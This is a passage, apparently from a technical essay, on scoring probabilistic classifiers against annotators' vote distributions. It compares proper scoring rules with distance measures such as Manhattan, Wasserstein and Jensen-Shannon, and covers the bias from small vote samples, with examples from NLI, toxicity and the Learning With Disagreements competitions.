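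In theory, a model will do at least as well as another at every threshold if it has all the other's information and reports the exact probabilities given what it knows. The other model's probabilities need not be exact. For example, a model that reads a comment with its thread and reports exact probabilities never does worse on average than any model that reads only the comment. Ehm and colleagues acknowledge that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, so in practice the curves may well cross.

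A recent study of AI capabilities shows how the diagrams work. METR, a research non-profit, estimates AI systems' time horizons. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of the software tasks that it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a professional engineer. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. To estimate a time horizon, statisticians fit a curve that predicts a system's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a human. Successes and failures in repeated attempts take the place of annotators' votes.

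*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. Its baseline, a variant of METR's method, assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. The paper compares this baseline with two alternatives, one that replaces the line with a flexible curve and another that also models the difficulty of individual tasks. The researchers used all three methods to make predictions for families of tasks that they had left out of the fitting.

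The loss at a threshold of 0.5 depends on the fitted curve only through the system's estimated 50% time horizon, because the curve predicts a success rate above 0.5 exactly when a task is shorter than that horizon. Likewise, the loss at 0.8 depends only on the estimated 80% horizon. Since the loss at a single threshold is noisy, Nguyen and Fithian averaged each loss over thresholds within 0.05 on either side. They computed these two averaged losses, as well as log loss and the Brier score, with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both alternatives had a lower average loss than the baseline on all 12 measures.

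The alternatives' twelve wins do not prove that they would win under every proper rule, but the Murphy diagram shows how the comparison varies by threshold. Above a threshold of about 0.4, the baseline's curve was higher (worse) than the others almost everywhere. This is good evidence for the new estimates of the 50% and 80% time horizons. The evidence is weaker for, say, a 20% horizon, or for a rule that puts most of its weight on low thresholds.

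Murphy diagrams may be inconclusive when neither forecast does better at every threshold, as *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) warns. Small test sets can also make the curves cross by chance, so Ehm and colleagues plot the difference between two curves with a 95% confidence band. The band applies to each threshold separately, so an evaluator who looks at a hundred thresholds could easily find a narrow dip outside it by chance.

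### Choosing a rule before seeing the results

Strictly proper rules can rank the same models differently, so a developer who computes several scores and publishes only the most favorable one can mislead readers without reporting a false number. Choosing the rule in advance prevents this, and the choice should depend on how people will use the predictions.

If users act on each item separately and their threshold is known, the evaluator can measure the loss at that threshold. If only a plausible range of thresholds is known, the bounded Brier score is more relevant than the full one. Flores and colleagues treat fixed quotas as a different problem. A team that can review only 100 comments a day needs the 100 most likely to be toxic, so the evaluator should count how many toxic comments are among the model's top 100.

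Researchers often don't follow this logic when they choose metrics. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in more than half the papers, while the Brier score and log loss were rare. At the third, a health conference, the most common was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one.

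AUC is a poor substitute for a proper score when users will act on the probabilities, because changing the predictions without changing their order leaves AUC the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also cites David Hand's result that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC averages decision losses with undesirable weights. These weights come from the model's predictions, so comparing two models by AUC can amount to testing them on different groups of users.

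Users of a public benchmark have different thresholds, so either log loss or the Brier score is a reasonable main measure. Log loss is better if users care about rare labels and the votes are reliable enough to measure those labels' shares. The Brier score is safer if many votes are careless or some models output exact zeros. For ordered labels, the ranked probability score is a good choice unless polarised items are the main interest.

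The evaluator should also decide in advance which version of the formula to use, how to weight each item and label, and how to treat zero probabilities. If a secondary rule reverses the ranking, the evaluator should keep the planned measure and publish the Murphy diagram for each label, so that users can see which model does better at their own thresholds.

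## Estimating the target from annotators' votes

Nobody can observe the annotator distribution, but one vote per item from a randomly chosen annotator is enough to estimate a model's expected log loss or Brier score without bias, because expected loss is linear in the target. *Same Target, Different Basins* includes a short proof for log loss.

A single vote is still very noisy. On the sentence pair with shares of 62, 25 and 13, the overconfident model B scores better than the exact model A on 62% of single votes. But on a test set of 100 pairs with these shares and one vote each, A's average log loss will be lower than B's by about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.17, so B will almost never have the lower average loss.

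If an evaluator draws $n$ items at random and collects $m$ independent votes on each, the variance of a model's average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{votes}}}{m}\right).$$

$V_{\text{items}}$ measures how much the expected loss varies from item to item, and $V_{\text{votes}}$ is the average variance between votes on the same item. More votes per item shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. If both variances are 1, for example, 1,000 votes give a variance of 0.002 when spread over 1,000 items and 0.006 when spread over 200. When new items are cheap, it is therefore better to collect a few votes on each of many items. The same formula applies when comparing two models, with the difference between their losses in place of the loss.

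The formula assumes that votes are independent, but they are not if the same few people label everything. A strict annotator is strict on every item, and adding items does not average that out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulates this effect. When the simulations accounted for raters' behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item for one metric, mean absolute error, rose from 40 to 100 on a dataset of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

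### Why few votes inflate KL divergence

KL divergence is cross-entropy minus the entropy of the annotator distribution. An evaluator who has only votes must subtract the entropy of the vote shares instead. Small samples tend to be more unanimous than the population they come from, so the evaluator usually subtracts too little. With one vote per item, the vote shares have zero entropy and the KL divergence equals the log loss.

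If $D$ is the KL divergence and $H$ the entropy, the average result over repeated samples of annotators is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(\hat{\pi},p)\bigr] = D(\pi,p) + \Bigl(H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\hat{\pi})\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The prediction $p$ does not appear in the large brackets, so the inflation is the same for every model. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive its approximate size. The inflation equals the average KL divergence between the vote shares and the true distribution, which for a reasonably large $m$ is close to the average of $\sum_k (\hat{\pi}_k-\pi_k)^2/(2\pi_k)$. The expected value of each squared error is $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)/m$, so the sum becomes

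$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1-\pi_k}{2m} = \frac{K-1}{2m}.$$

With three labels, the inflation is about 0.2 for five votes and 0.01 for a hundred. For the sentence pair, the exact figure with five votes is 0.235, so on average model A, which is perfect, would appear to have a KL divergence of 0.235 instead of 0, and model B 1.089 instead of 0.854. The difference between them is still 0.854.

Ratios are not preserved in the same way. If two models have true divergences of 0.10 and 0.05, their measured divergences with five votes per item will be 0.30 and 0.25. A paper would then report that the second model reduces the error by about 17%, when the true reduction is 50%.

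Comparisons between datasets are also unsafe. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses KL divergence from the vote shares as its main measure on ten image collections. One collection has ten classes and an average of 4.5 votes per image, while another has two classes and about 100 votes per image. By the formula, the inflation is about 1.0 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

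The figure of 1.0 is probably much too high. The approximation works only if annotators have a fair chance of choosing every label, and most images have only a few plausible labels. With five votes, a label with a true share of 0.001 adds about 0.005 to the inflation, but the formula adds 0.1 for it.

The Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(K-1)/(2m)$ to the entropy of the votes, has the same weakness. If five people all say "cat" and there are ten possible labels, the corrected entropy is 0.9, although nobody disagreed. No correction can be exactly right on average for every distribution, because the average of any statistic computed from $m$ votes is a polynomial in the true probabilities, and entropy is not. Better approximations exist, and they can change results considerably. When Arora and colleagues repeated a study of nouns and the adjectives that modify them, a better entropy estimator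 nearly halved the measured association.

The squared distance between a prediction and the vote shares is easier to repair. Few votes inflate it by exactly $(1-\sum_k \pi_k^2)/m$, which is 0.107 for the sentence pair with five votes. If each item has at least two votes, an evaluator can remove this bias by subtracting

$$\frac{1-\sum_k \hat{\pi}_k^2}{m-1}.$$

For log loss, the simplest solution is to report the average loss, which needs no correction, and to use KL divergence only to compare models scored on the same votes.

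### How many votes a model needs for training

Training a model on vote shares takes fewer votes per item than measuring its KL divergence, because errors in individual targets tend to cancel out over thousands of items. Kohli (2026) studied this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* by training DeBERTa, a small language model already trained on natural language inference, on 2,179 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and testing it on another 467.

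The training targets were majority labels, the shares of all 100 votes, or smoothed labels. Smoothing takes a fixed fraction of the probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all three labels. It costs nothing, so it shows whether real votes teach the model anything beyond being less confident in general. Kohli tried five fractions between 0.05 and 0.5 and averaged each result over five training runs:

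| Measure | Majority labels | Smoothed labels (range) | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.769 | 0.762–0.775 | 0.778 |
| Calibration error against majority labels | 0.036 | 0.047–0.201 | 0.098 |
| Calibration error against vote shares | 0.090 | 0.050–0.077 | 0.031 |
| Squared distance from vote shares | 0.118 | 0.095–0.109 | 0.079 |
| KL divergence from vote shares | 0.226 | 0.175–0.201 | 0.136 |
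| Entropy correlation (higher is better) | 0.487 | 0.446–0.489 | 0.643 |

Entropy correlation is the correlation across items between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the votes. It measures whether the model is uncertain about the items that divide people. Smoothing did not improve it, because smoothed labels all have the same entropy and so contain no information about which items are contested. Using a single number to rescale the confidence of the model trained on majority labels also did little, giving a correlation of 0.491 and a KL divergence of 0.212.

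Majority labels did best on only one measure, calibration error against majority labels. On that measure, a prediction of 0.62 for entailment counts as underconfident even when 62% of annotators chose it. The difference in accuracy between majority labels and vote shares was not statistically significant.

Smoothing did better than vote shares only on the third of the test items with the most disagreement. There, the heaviest smoothing, which takes half the probability away from every majority label, gave a KL divergence of 0.143, compared with 0.167 for vote shares. On the third with the least disagreement, it gave 0.265, compared with 0.121, because it takes away too much probability when annotators mostly agree.

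Vote shares kept their advantage with a larger model (RoBERTa), with a version of DeBERTa that had no earlier training on the task, and on two other splits of the data. The model trained on vote shares had learned to minimise KL divergence, but the advantage also appeared in squared distance and entropy correlation, which no version of the model was trained on. Because the training and test targets came from the same pool of annotators, Kohli also trained on 80 of the 100 votes per item and tested against the other 20. KL divergence was still lower for vote shares (0.171) than for the better of two levels of smoothing (0.212).

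Both figures are 0.035 higher than with 100 test votes, close to the increase of about 0.04 that the inflation formula predicts (from 0.01 with 100 votes to 0.05 with 20). The difference between the methods stayed at 0.041. Entropy correlation fell from 0.643 to 0.577, presumably because entropies based on 20 votes are noisier. The check is good evidence that the model did not merely fit the noise in one set of votes, but not that it would match a different population. ChaosNLI publishes only vote counts, so the same person may have contributed training votes on one item and test votes on another.

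Kohli then trained the model on smaller random samples of the votes. The percentages show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100 votes each sample achieved:

| Training votes per item | KL divergence | Share of gain | Entropy correlation | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
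| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mainly on the probability of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. With ten votes per item, adding a third of a vote to each label's count before computing the shares lowered the KL divergence to 0.137, about the same as with a hundred votes.

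The pattern was similar on DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations, each of which at least 58 people rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes per conversation gave 90% of the gain in KL divergence but only 62% of the gain in entropy correlation, and 20 votes gave 97% and 90%, respectively. Kohli calls this test exploratory because it differs from the first in several ways. Kohli also did not compare vote shares with smoothing on these conversations.

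These counts apply only to training labels. The test targets always used the full set of votes, as did the validation targets that determined which version of the model to keep. Ten annotators would be too few for a test set, because ten votes would inflate the KL divergence on a contested three-label item by about 0.1, which is more than the whole improvement from majority labels to vote shares. Kohli also kept the set of training items fixed, so the results do not show whether a developer should buy more votes or more items.

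How the model receives the votes may matter too. *Same Target, Different Basins* compared training on vote shares with training on individual votes, using CIFAR-10H images and the same expected objective for both methods. With five votes per image, the log loss against the full annotator distribution was 0.586 for vote shares and 0.560 for individual votes, with one vote drawn at random per image in each pass through the data. With all the votes, the two methods did about equally well. The evidence for a difference at five votes is modest, since it comes from only five training runs.

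### Mistakes among the votes

As votes accumulate, the vote shares converge on the annotator distribution, which includes the annotators' mistakes. A study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues gives some idea of how common these mistakes are. Four people explained their labels for 500 sentence pairs and later judged the explanations. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations. The ones they did not uphold, about 11%, came from 188 of the pairs.

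One sentence pair shows how hard it is to separate label errors from valid disagreement. The first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The annotators who chose entailment and contradiction later rejected their own explanations, so both labels are errors under the study's definition. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction.

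Dropping unpopular labels to remove mistakes would also remove many legitimate labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from their first round by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. When they instead ranked the labels by how often the other annotators in the study's own small group had approved the explanations, 47 of the lowest 100 were errors. The comparison somewhat favours the second ranking, because that group had also decided what counted as an error, but about half of the labels it placed lowest were still legitimate.

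Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that separates item difficulty from annotators' stable habits and momentary lapses. The rate at which people rejected their own labels varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between items. Four annotators are too few to settle this, but the result suggests that a withdrawn label partly reflects how self-critical the annotator is.

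*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a competition that used the first-round labels as targets, from before the annotators had rejected any. Such targets suit a model meant to predict people's first answers rather than their considered views.

Automatically correcting annotators' mistakes can distort the target more than the mistakes themselves. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how reliably each annotator reports it. Kohli applied it to DICES-990 and to a smaller set of 350 conversations. The method assigned more than 99% probability to a single label for 92% of the conversations in DICES-990 and 98% in the smaller set, removing most of the disagreement. With ten votes per conversation in the smaller set, the KL divergence from the full vote shares was 4.29 after cleaning and 0.32 for the raw votes. This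 comparison treats the full vote shares as correct, so it would be unfair to the method if each conversation had one right answer.

### When a fact settles the question

Some questions have one right answer. Schmarje and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images officially labelled "cat", for which the share of people who chose "cat" ranges from 100% down to 4%. For the hardest images, the majority chose dog, frog or deer. A model that matches the votes on those images presumably copies a human error, as it would for the photograph of a deer that most people took for a dog.

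Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied a dataset of skin photographs with 419 possible conditions, in which dermatologists ranked the diagnoses they considered plausible. Stutz and colleagues separate annotation uncertainty, which more or better-trained dermatologists can reduce, from inherent uncertainty, which remains because a photograph may not contain enough information to identify the condition.

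To measure the first kind, the researchers generated many distributions over conditions compatible with the dermatologists' rankings of each case, then scored classifiers against all of them. In one case, the leading diagnosis was melanoma in some distributions and hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, in others. One classifier left melanoma out of its three suggestions, so it included the leading diagnosis in 70% of the distributions. Another suggested both conditions, so it included the leading diagnosis every time. Across the dataset, a classifier's top-three accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which distributions the researchers used.

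The size of this variation depends on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists, a setting that the data do not determine. Stutz and colleagues also warn that their estimates may not converge on the true probabilities even with unlimited annotators, because the assumed model of how annotators answer may be wrong.

Suppose biopsies show that 30% of lesions with a certain appearance are malignant, but only 10% of dermatologists call them malignant from a photograph. Against the dermatologists' votes, a model that predicts 0.10 has an excess Brier score of 0, and one that predicts 0.30 has an excess of 0.08. Against the biopsy results, these scores are reversed. Recruiting more dermatologists would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. When outcomes like biopsy results are available, the evaluator should use them as the labels, and the same proper scoring rules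 apply.

### Whose votes they are

A question like toxicity may have no external test, such as a biopsy, to settle it, but the votes can still come from annotators who don't represent the site's readers. Suppose 90% of the annotators belong to one community, in which 10% of people call a comment toxic, and the rest belong to another, in which 70% do. As votes accumulate, the share calling the comment toxic will approach 0.16. If the site's readers come equally from both communities, the correct target is 0.40. A moderation team that reviews comments above a threshold of 0.20 would therefore miss this one if it relied on the annotators' vote share.

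An evaluator who has recorded each annotator's community can correct the bias by averaging the loss within each community and then weighting those averages by the communities' shares of the readership. The score is then unbiased for the readers, provided the annotators are typical of their communities. It is also noisier, because a tenth of the votes now carry half the weight.

The way a task is set up can also bias all annotators in the same direction. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that annotators who see a proposed class for an object before they answer can lean towards confirming it, which makes that class's vote share too high. A statistical correction reduced this bias by up to about 50%, judged against votes on the same objects without a proposal. The researchers could measure the bias only because they had collected those other votes. A bias that annotators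 share with the model is harder to detect. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, describes this shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations.

Even a perfectly representative average can hide a split between two groups that each agree internally. If half the readers find a comment offensive and the other half find it harmless, the share who find it offensive is 0.5. The share is also 0.5 if every reader is undecided and would answer differently from one day to the next. A model that reports 0.5 gets the best possible expected score in both cases, although in the first it is badly wrong about every reader. A model given each reader's group could have a Brier score of 0 in the first case, instead of 0.5.

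To detect such groups, an evaluator needs to know which votes came from the same person. Chew and colleagues propose looking for pairs of annotators who accept each other's labels more often than the difficulty of the items and their general leniency would predict. The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe had a separate task of predicting each annotator's own label. Neither approach is possible with a dataset like ChaosNLI, which contains only the total votes for each label.

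## Proper scores compared with distances between distributions

An evaluator can also measure the distance between the predicted distribution and the vote shares. The organisers of Learning With Disagreements, a series of competitions in which teams predict annotators' labels, compared predictions with vote shares using cross-entropy in 2021 and 2023. In 2025 they replaced it with Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities and the vote shares, and Wasserstein distance for ordered labels. Both are easy to interpret, but neither is proper when items have only a few votes.

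Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, report that the 2021 competition also used F1, a measure related to accuracy, to score predictions against single labels. The 2023 competition covered hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensiveness. The organisers did not want to assume a true label for these, so they made cross-entropy the main measure, but they noticed that its values were not comparable across datasets. The overall winner scored 0.185 on abusive messages to chatbots and 0.472 on offensive tweets. Annotators were unanimous on 86% of the chatbot conversations but only 42% of the tweets, so the lowest achievable cross-entropy was much higher for the tweets.

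### Testing the complaints about cross-entropy

Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) argued for the change in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*. They listed nine properties that a measure should have and found that, with two labels, cross-entropy has only two. By their account, Manhattan distance and Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) have all nine.

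The table shows three of their complaints. Each distribution covers two labels and is written as the share of one of them. The last two columns give the excess losses under log loss (KL divergence) and the Brier score (squared distance).

| Complaint | Votes | Prediction | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions get different scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
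| | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping votes and prediction changes the score | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.237 | 0.218 |
| | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.979 | 0.286 | 0.218 |
| The closer prediction scores worse | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.763 | 2.438 | 0.020 |
| | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.441 | 0.116 | 0.080 |

Subtracting entropy removes the first complaint. It reduces but does not eliminate the asymmetry, though it is not obvious that a score should be symmetric, because giving zero probability to a label that some people choose is a different mistake from giving some probability to a label that nobody chooses.

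The third complaint remains, although the size of the effect is artificial. The true cross-entropy of a prediction of 1.00 is infinite, and the value of 2.763 implies that Rizzi and colleagues replaced the zero with about $10^{-12}$. If the model that predicted 1.00 had instead given the less popular label a probability of 0.015, it would have scored better than the model that predicted 0.70. Whether a prediction of 1.00 deserves the worse score depends on how much it matters that the model ruled out an answer that one annotator in ten gave.

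The same floor is why their example breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. With a vote share of 0.70 and predictions of 0.95 and 1.00, cross-entropy from 0.70 to 1.00 is 8.29 directly and 2.32 through 0.95. Without the floor, both values would be infinite and the rule would hold in this example. But KL divergence does break the rule for ordinary probabilities. If the prediction of 1.00 becomes 0.99, the divergence is 0.78 directly and 0.37 through 0.95. Squared distance breaks the rule too. Breaking the rule matters little for a leaderboard, which needs only each model's distance from the votes.

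Another property, which Rizzi and colleagues call transitivity, requires that if one prediction is closer to the votes than another, the two predictions must be closer to each other than the worse one is to the votes. They say Manhattan distance has this property, but a vote share of 0.5 with predictions of 0.4 and 0.7 is a counterexample. Summed over both classes, the predictions' distances from the votes are 0.2 and 0.4, while their distance from each other is 0.6. There is no reason to require this property of a useful measure, because two models can err in opposite directions.

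When there are two labels, squared distance is symmetric, gives every perfect prediction a score of zero and always gives the closer prediction a better score, so none of the three complaints in the table applies to it. Rizzi and colleagues tested Euclidean distance but not its square, which is the version that comes from a proper rule.

### More than two labels

Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred distances work less well with more than two labels. They want any prediction with the right top label to beat any prediction with the wrong one, but Euclidean distance doesn't guarantee this. If the vote shares are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, a prediction of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has the right top label and a distance of 0.20, while a prediction of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 has the wrong top label and a smaller distance of 0.14.

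Even with two labels, no measure could both satisfy this requirement and always favour the closer prediction. If one label's vote share is 0.51, a prediction of 1.00 has the right top label, but a prediction of 0.49 is much closer despite having the wrong one. An evaluator who cares about the top label can report accuracy as well.

Another of their examples is a fair criticism of the Brier score. Suppose the votes split 30–70 between two of six labels. One model spreads its probability evenly over the four labels that nobody chose, while a second puts all of it on the label with 30% of the votes. The Euclidean distance from the votes is 0.91 for the first model and 0.99 for the second, so the first scores better despite giving no probability to either chosen label. Squaring the distances does not change the order. Manhattan distance is lower for the second model, at 1.4 against 2. Log loss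 is infinite for both, but with the floor of $10^{-12}$ it is also lower for the second.

Rizzi and colleagues recomputed the 2023 rankings to see whether the choice matters in practice. Replacing cross-entropy with Manhattan distance changed the rank of 79% of teams, by an average of 2.1 places. Only 2% of teams ranked differently under Manhattan and Euclidean distance, but this is not independent support for either, because all four datasets had two labels. With two labels, Manhattan distance is always $\sqrt{2}$ times Euclidean distance.

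Extreme predictions probably explain some of the differences from cross-entropy. On the misogyny dataset, the best systems had a cross-entropy of 0.469, while a baseline that always gave the most common label a probability of 1 scored 8.908. One team did worse than the baseline, at 11.595, although its F1 was 59 and the baseline's was 42. Scores this high depend heavily on the floor set on predicted probabilities, so the organisers had good reason to be dissatisfied with cross-entropy. A bounded proper score such as the Brier score would have avoided this problem.

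### Why Manhattan distance rewards the wrong report

With two labels, the Manhattan distance between a prediction $p$ and a vote share $\hat{\pi}$ is $2|\hat{\pi}-p|$. A model has to make its prediction without knowing which annotators will vote, so its best report minimises the average of this distance over possible samples. The mean minimises an average squared difference, but the median minimises an average absolute difference. The best report is therefore the median vote share, which can differ from the true probability when votes are few:

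| Annotators | Best report if the true share is 0.70 | Best report if the true share is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With five annotators and a true probability of 0.70, there is a 53% chance that at least four choose the label, so the median share is 0.80. Reporting 0.80 gives an expected distance of 0.334, compared with 0.346 for reporting 0.70. The distortion shrinks as the number of annotators grows, because the median count is always within one vote of the expected count.

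Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, proved the general result for two outcomes. In one example, the true probability is 0.6, but the best report with six observations is 2/3. They also showed that, for any number of observations, the best report is complete certainty if an uncertain outcome is lopsided enough. With five annotators, this happens whenever the less common label's true share is below about 0.13. For example, if 10% of readers find a comment toxic, a model that reports zero has an expected distance of 0.200, while a model that reports 0.10 has an expected distance of 0.236.

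With a single vote, Manhattan distance is exactly twice the linear score, which is improper. It therefore also favours the overconfident model B over the exact model A on the sentence pair with votes of 62, 25 and 13. With five votes, it ranks A ahead of B, with expected distances of 0.46 and 0.74, but a model can still lower its expected distance by distorting its probabilities less than B does or by ignoring rare labels.

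These vote counts are typical of the 2025 competition. Leonardelli and colleagues report an average of about 5 votes per item in the irony dataset and about 4.5 in the sarcasm dataset. Four annotators labelled every item in the paraphrase dataset and in VariErr. On the irony data, two systems tied for first place with average distances of 0.422 and 0.428. The team that scored 0.428 had trained its models to minimise Manhattan distance, which pushes predictions towards median vote shares. It also used extra training data and averaged several models, so its result does not show how much the choice of loss helped.

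More votes do not solve the problem if the model has less information than the annotators. Suppose a comment looks harmless or toxic depending on its thread, which is not in the model's input. In 60% of threads no annotator would call it toxic, and in the other 40% all of them would. The probability that a random annotator calls it toxic is 0.40, which is the best report under any strictly proper rule. Under Manhattan distance the best report is zero, however many people vote, because the median share of toxic votes is zero.

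### Distances to the truth and distances to votes

If evaluators knew the annotator distribution, Manhattan distance to it would be a reasonable measure of error. With two labels, the Brier score and Manhattan distance even rank predictions for a single item in the same order, because both depend only on the size of the error. Manhattan distance becomes a problem when evaluators replace the annotator distribution with a small sample of votes. This replacement increases expected squared distance by the same amount for every model, but the increase in expected Manhattan distance depends on the model's prediction.

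Gneiting and Raftery cite a related 1985 result by Nau on which distances have a proper scoring rule that always ranks forecasts by their distance from the truth. For distributions with densities, no such rule exists for Manhattan distance or for Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The result does not contradict the two-label case, because it applies to distributions with densities, but an evaluator cannot generally expect to find a proper score that reproduces a Manhattan ranking.

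Climate scientists face the same problem when they compare a model's distribution of temperatures with a limited number of observations. In *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) call a distance $k$-proper if the true distribution has the lowest expected distance to a sample of $k$ observations. They proved that every divergence derived from a proper scoring rule is $k$-proper for every $k$.

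Wasserstein and Hellinger distance are proper only in the limit of unlimited observations. In one simulation with a true probability of 0.25, a forecast of 0.10 had a lower expected Hellinger distance than the truth for samples of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10. KL divergence is $k$-proper, but only if the votes come first and the prediction second. (The formula printed in the paper has them the other way round. In that order, the divergence is infinite whenever a model gives any probability to a label that nobody in the sample chose.)

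### Wasserstein distance for ordered labels

Wasserstein distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale with $K$ labels, let $P_j$ be the predicted probability of labels 1 to $j$, and let $\hat{F}_j$ be their combined share of the votes. If each step has length 1, the distance is

$$W(\hat{\pi},p)=\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\bigl|P_j-\hat{F}_j\bigr|.$$

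The 2025 organisers used this distance for sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6 and paraphrase ratings from −5 to 5. They wanted to penalise near misses less, which is sensible for ratings, but each absolute difference again rewards reporting a median. Suppose 85% of annotators would rate a comment harmless, 10% moderate and 5% severe. If four annotators rate it, a model that is certain of "harmless" has an expected distance of 0.200, which is better than the 0.238 for a model with the exact probabilities.

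The ranked probability score also gives credit for near misses, but it squares the differences and is proper. In this example, the expected squared differences add up to 0.069 for the model that is certain and 0.044 for the exact model. The ranked probability score is therefore the better choice for ordered labels.

The difference also affects training. Bellemare and colleagues recommend the Cramér distance, which is the excess loss under the continuous version of the ranked probability score. They trained networks to predict the year of a song, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 audio features. Networks trained to minimise the Cramér distance did better on the test set than those trained to minimise the Wasserstein distance, even when judged by Wasserstein distance. The distortion is greatest here because each song has only one year.

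Leonardelli and colleagues call the new distances intuitive and robust, but note that the maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the dataset. It is 5 on the sarcasm scale and 10 on the paraphrase scale. The overall winner's distances of 0.746 and 1.200 are therefore about 15% and 12% of the maximum. Dividing by the maximum puts the scores on a common scale, but it does not make the measure proper or account for differences in the number of votes.

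### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint $m = (\hat{\pi}+p)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\hat{\pi},p)=\tfrac12 D(\hat{\pi},m)+\tfrac12 D(p,m),$$

where $D$ is KL divergence. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the midpoint gives some probability to every label that has any in either distribution. This makes it attractive to evaluators who want to avoid infinite losses.

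Jensen-Shannon divergence is not proper for small samples, although it distorts reports less than Manhattan distance does. If the true share is 0.70, the best report is about 0.82 with one annotator and 0.72 with five. Some evaluators take the square root, which increases the best reports to 1.00 and 0.80, the same as for Manhattan distance. Rizzi and colleagues give the formula for the divergence itself, but the values they print are square roots. Only the square root satisfies the triangle inequality, a property they wanted, but it favors less accurate probabilities.

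### Soft accuracy and the lawyers' preferences

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, took a different route to similar measures. They borrowed from remote sensing, where a patch of a satellite image may be part land and part water, and treated vote shares as degrees of membership in "fuzzy" sets. Their soft accuracy adds up the overlap between the votes and the prediction:

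$$\sum_k \min(\hat{\pi}_k,p_k)=1-\tfrac12\sum_k|\hat{\pi}_k-p_k|.$$

Soft accuracy is therefore Manhattan distance on a reversed scale, and it has the same best reports. Its advantage is that it is easy to interpret, since a value of 0.70 means that 70% of the predicted probability overlaps with the vote distribution. For a 50–50 item and a prediction of 0.20 and 0.80, soft accuracy is 0.70, while one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is about 0.93. Kurniawan and colleagues proved that soft accuracy never exceeds this second score, and they consider values like 0.93 misleading. That is a fair criticism of how the score is presented, but a score near its maximum can still rank models correctly.

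They also trained models with 14 methods on six datasets. Training with ordinary log loss on individual votes or vote shares usually worked best. In 23 of 26 comparisons, these methods did at least as well as training directly on the measure used for evaluation. On a set of tweets about Brexit, one model trained to maximise soft accuracy gave hate speech a probability of zero for every test item. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech in the data. Rarity would have this effect because the best report under soft accuracy is the median vote share, which is zero if most of the tweets that the model can't distinguish received no votes for hate speech.

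To find out which measures agree with expert judgment, Kurniawan and colleagues asked 18 lawyers to compare predictions for descriptions of legal problems. Each description could belong to several of 33 areas of law. The lawyers first chose the relevant areas themselves, then saw the outputs of two models and said which was more accurate, with the option of choosing both or neither. From about 1,200 such judgments, the researchers calculated a score for each of 13 training methods and correlated it with the methods' results on each measure:

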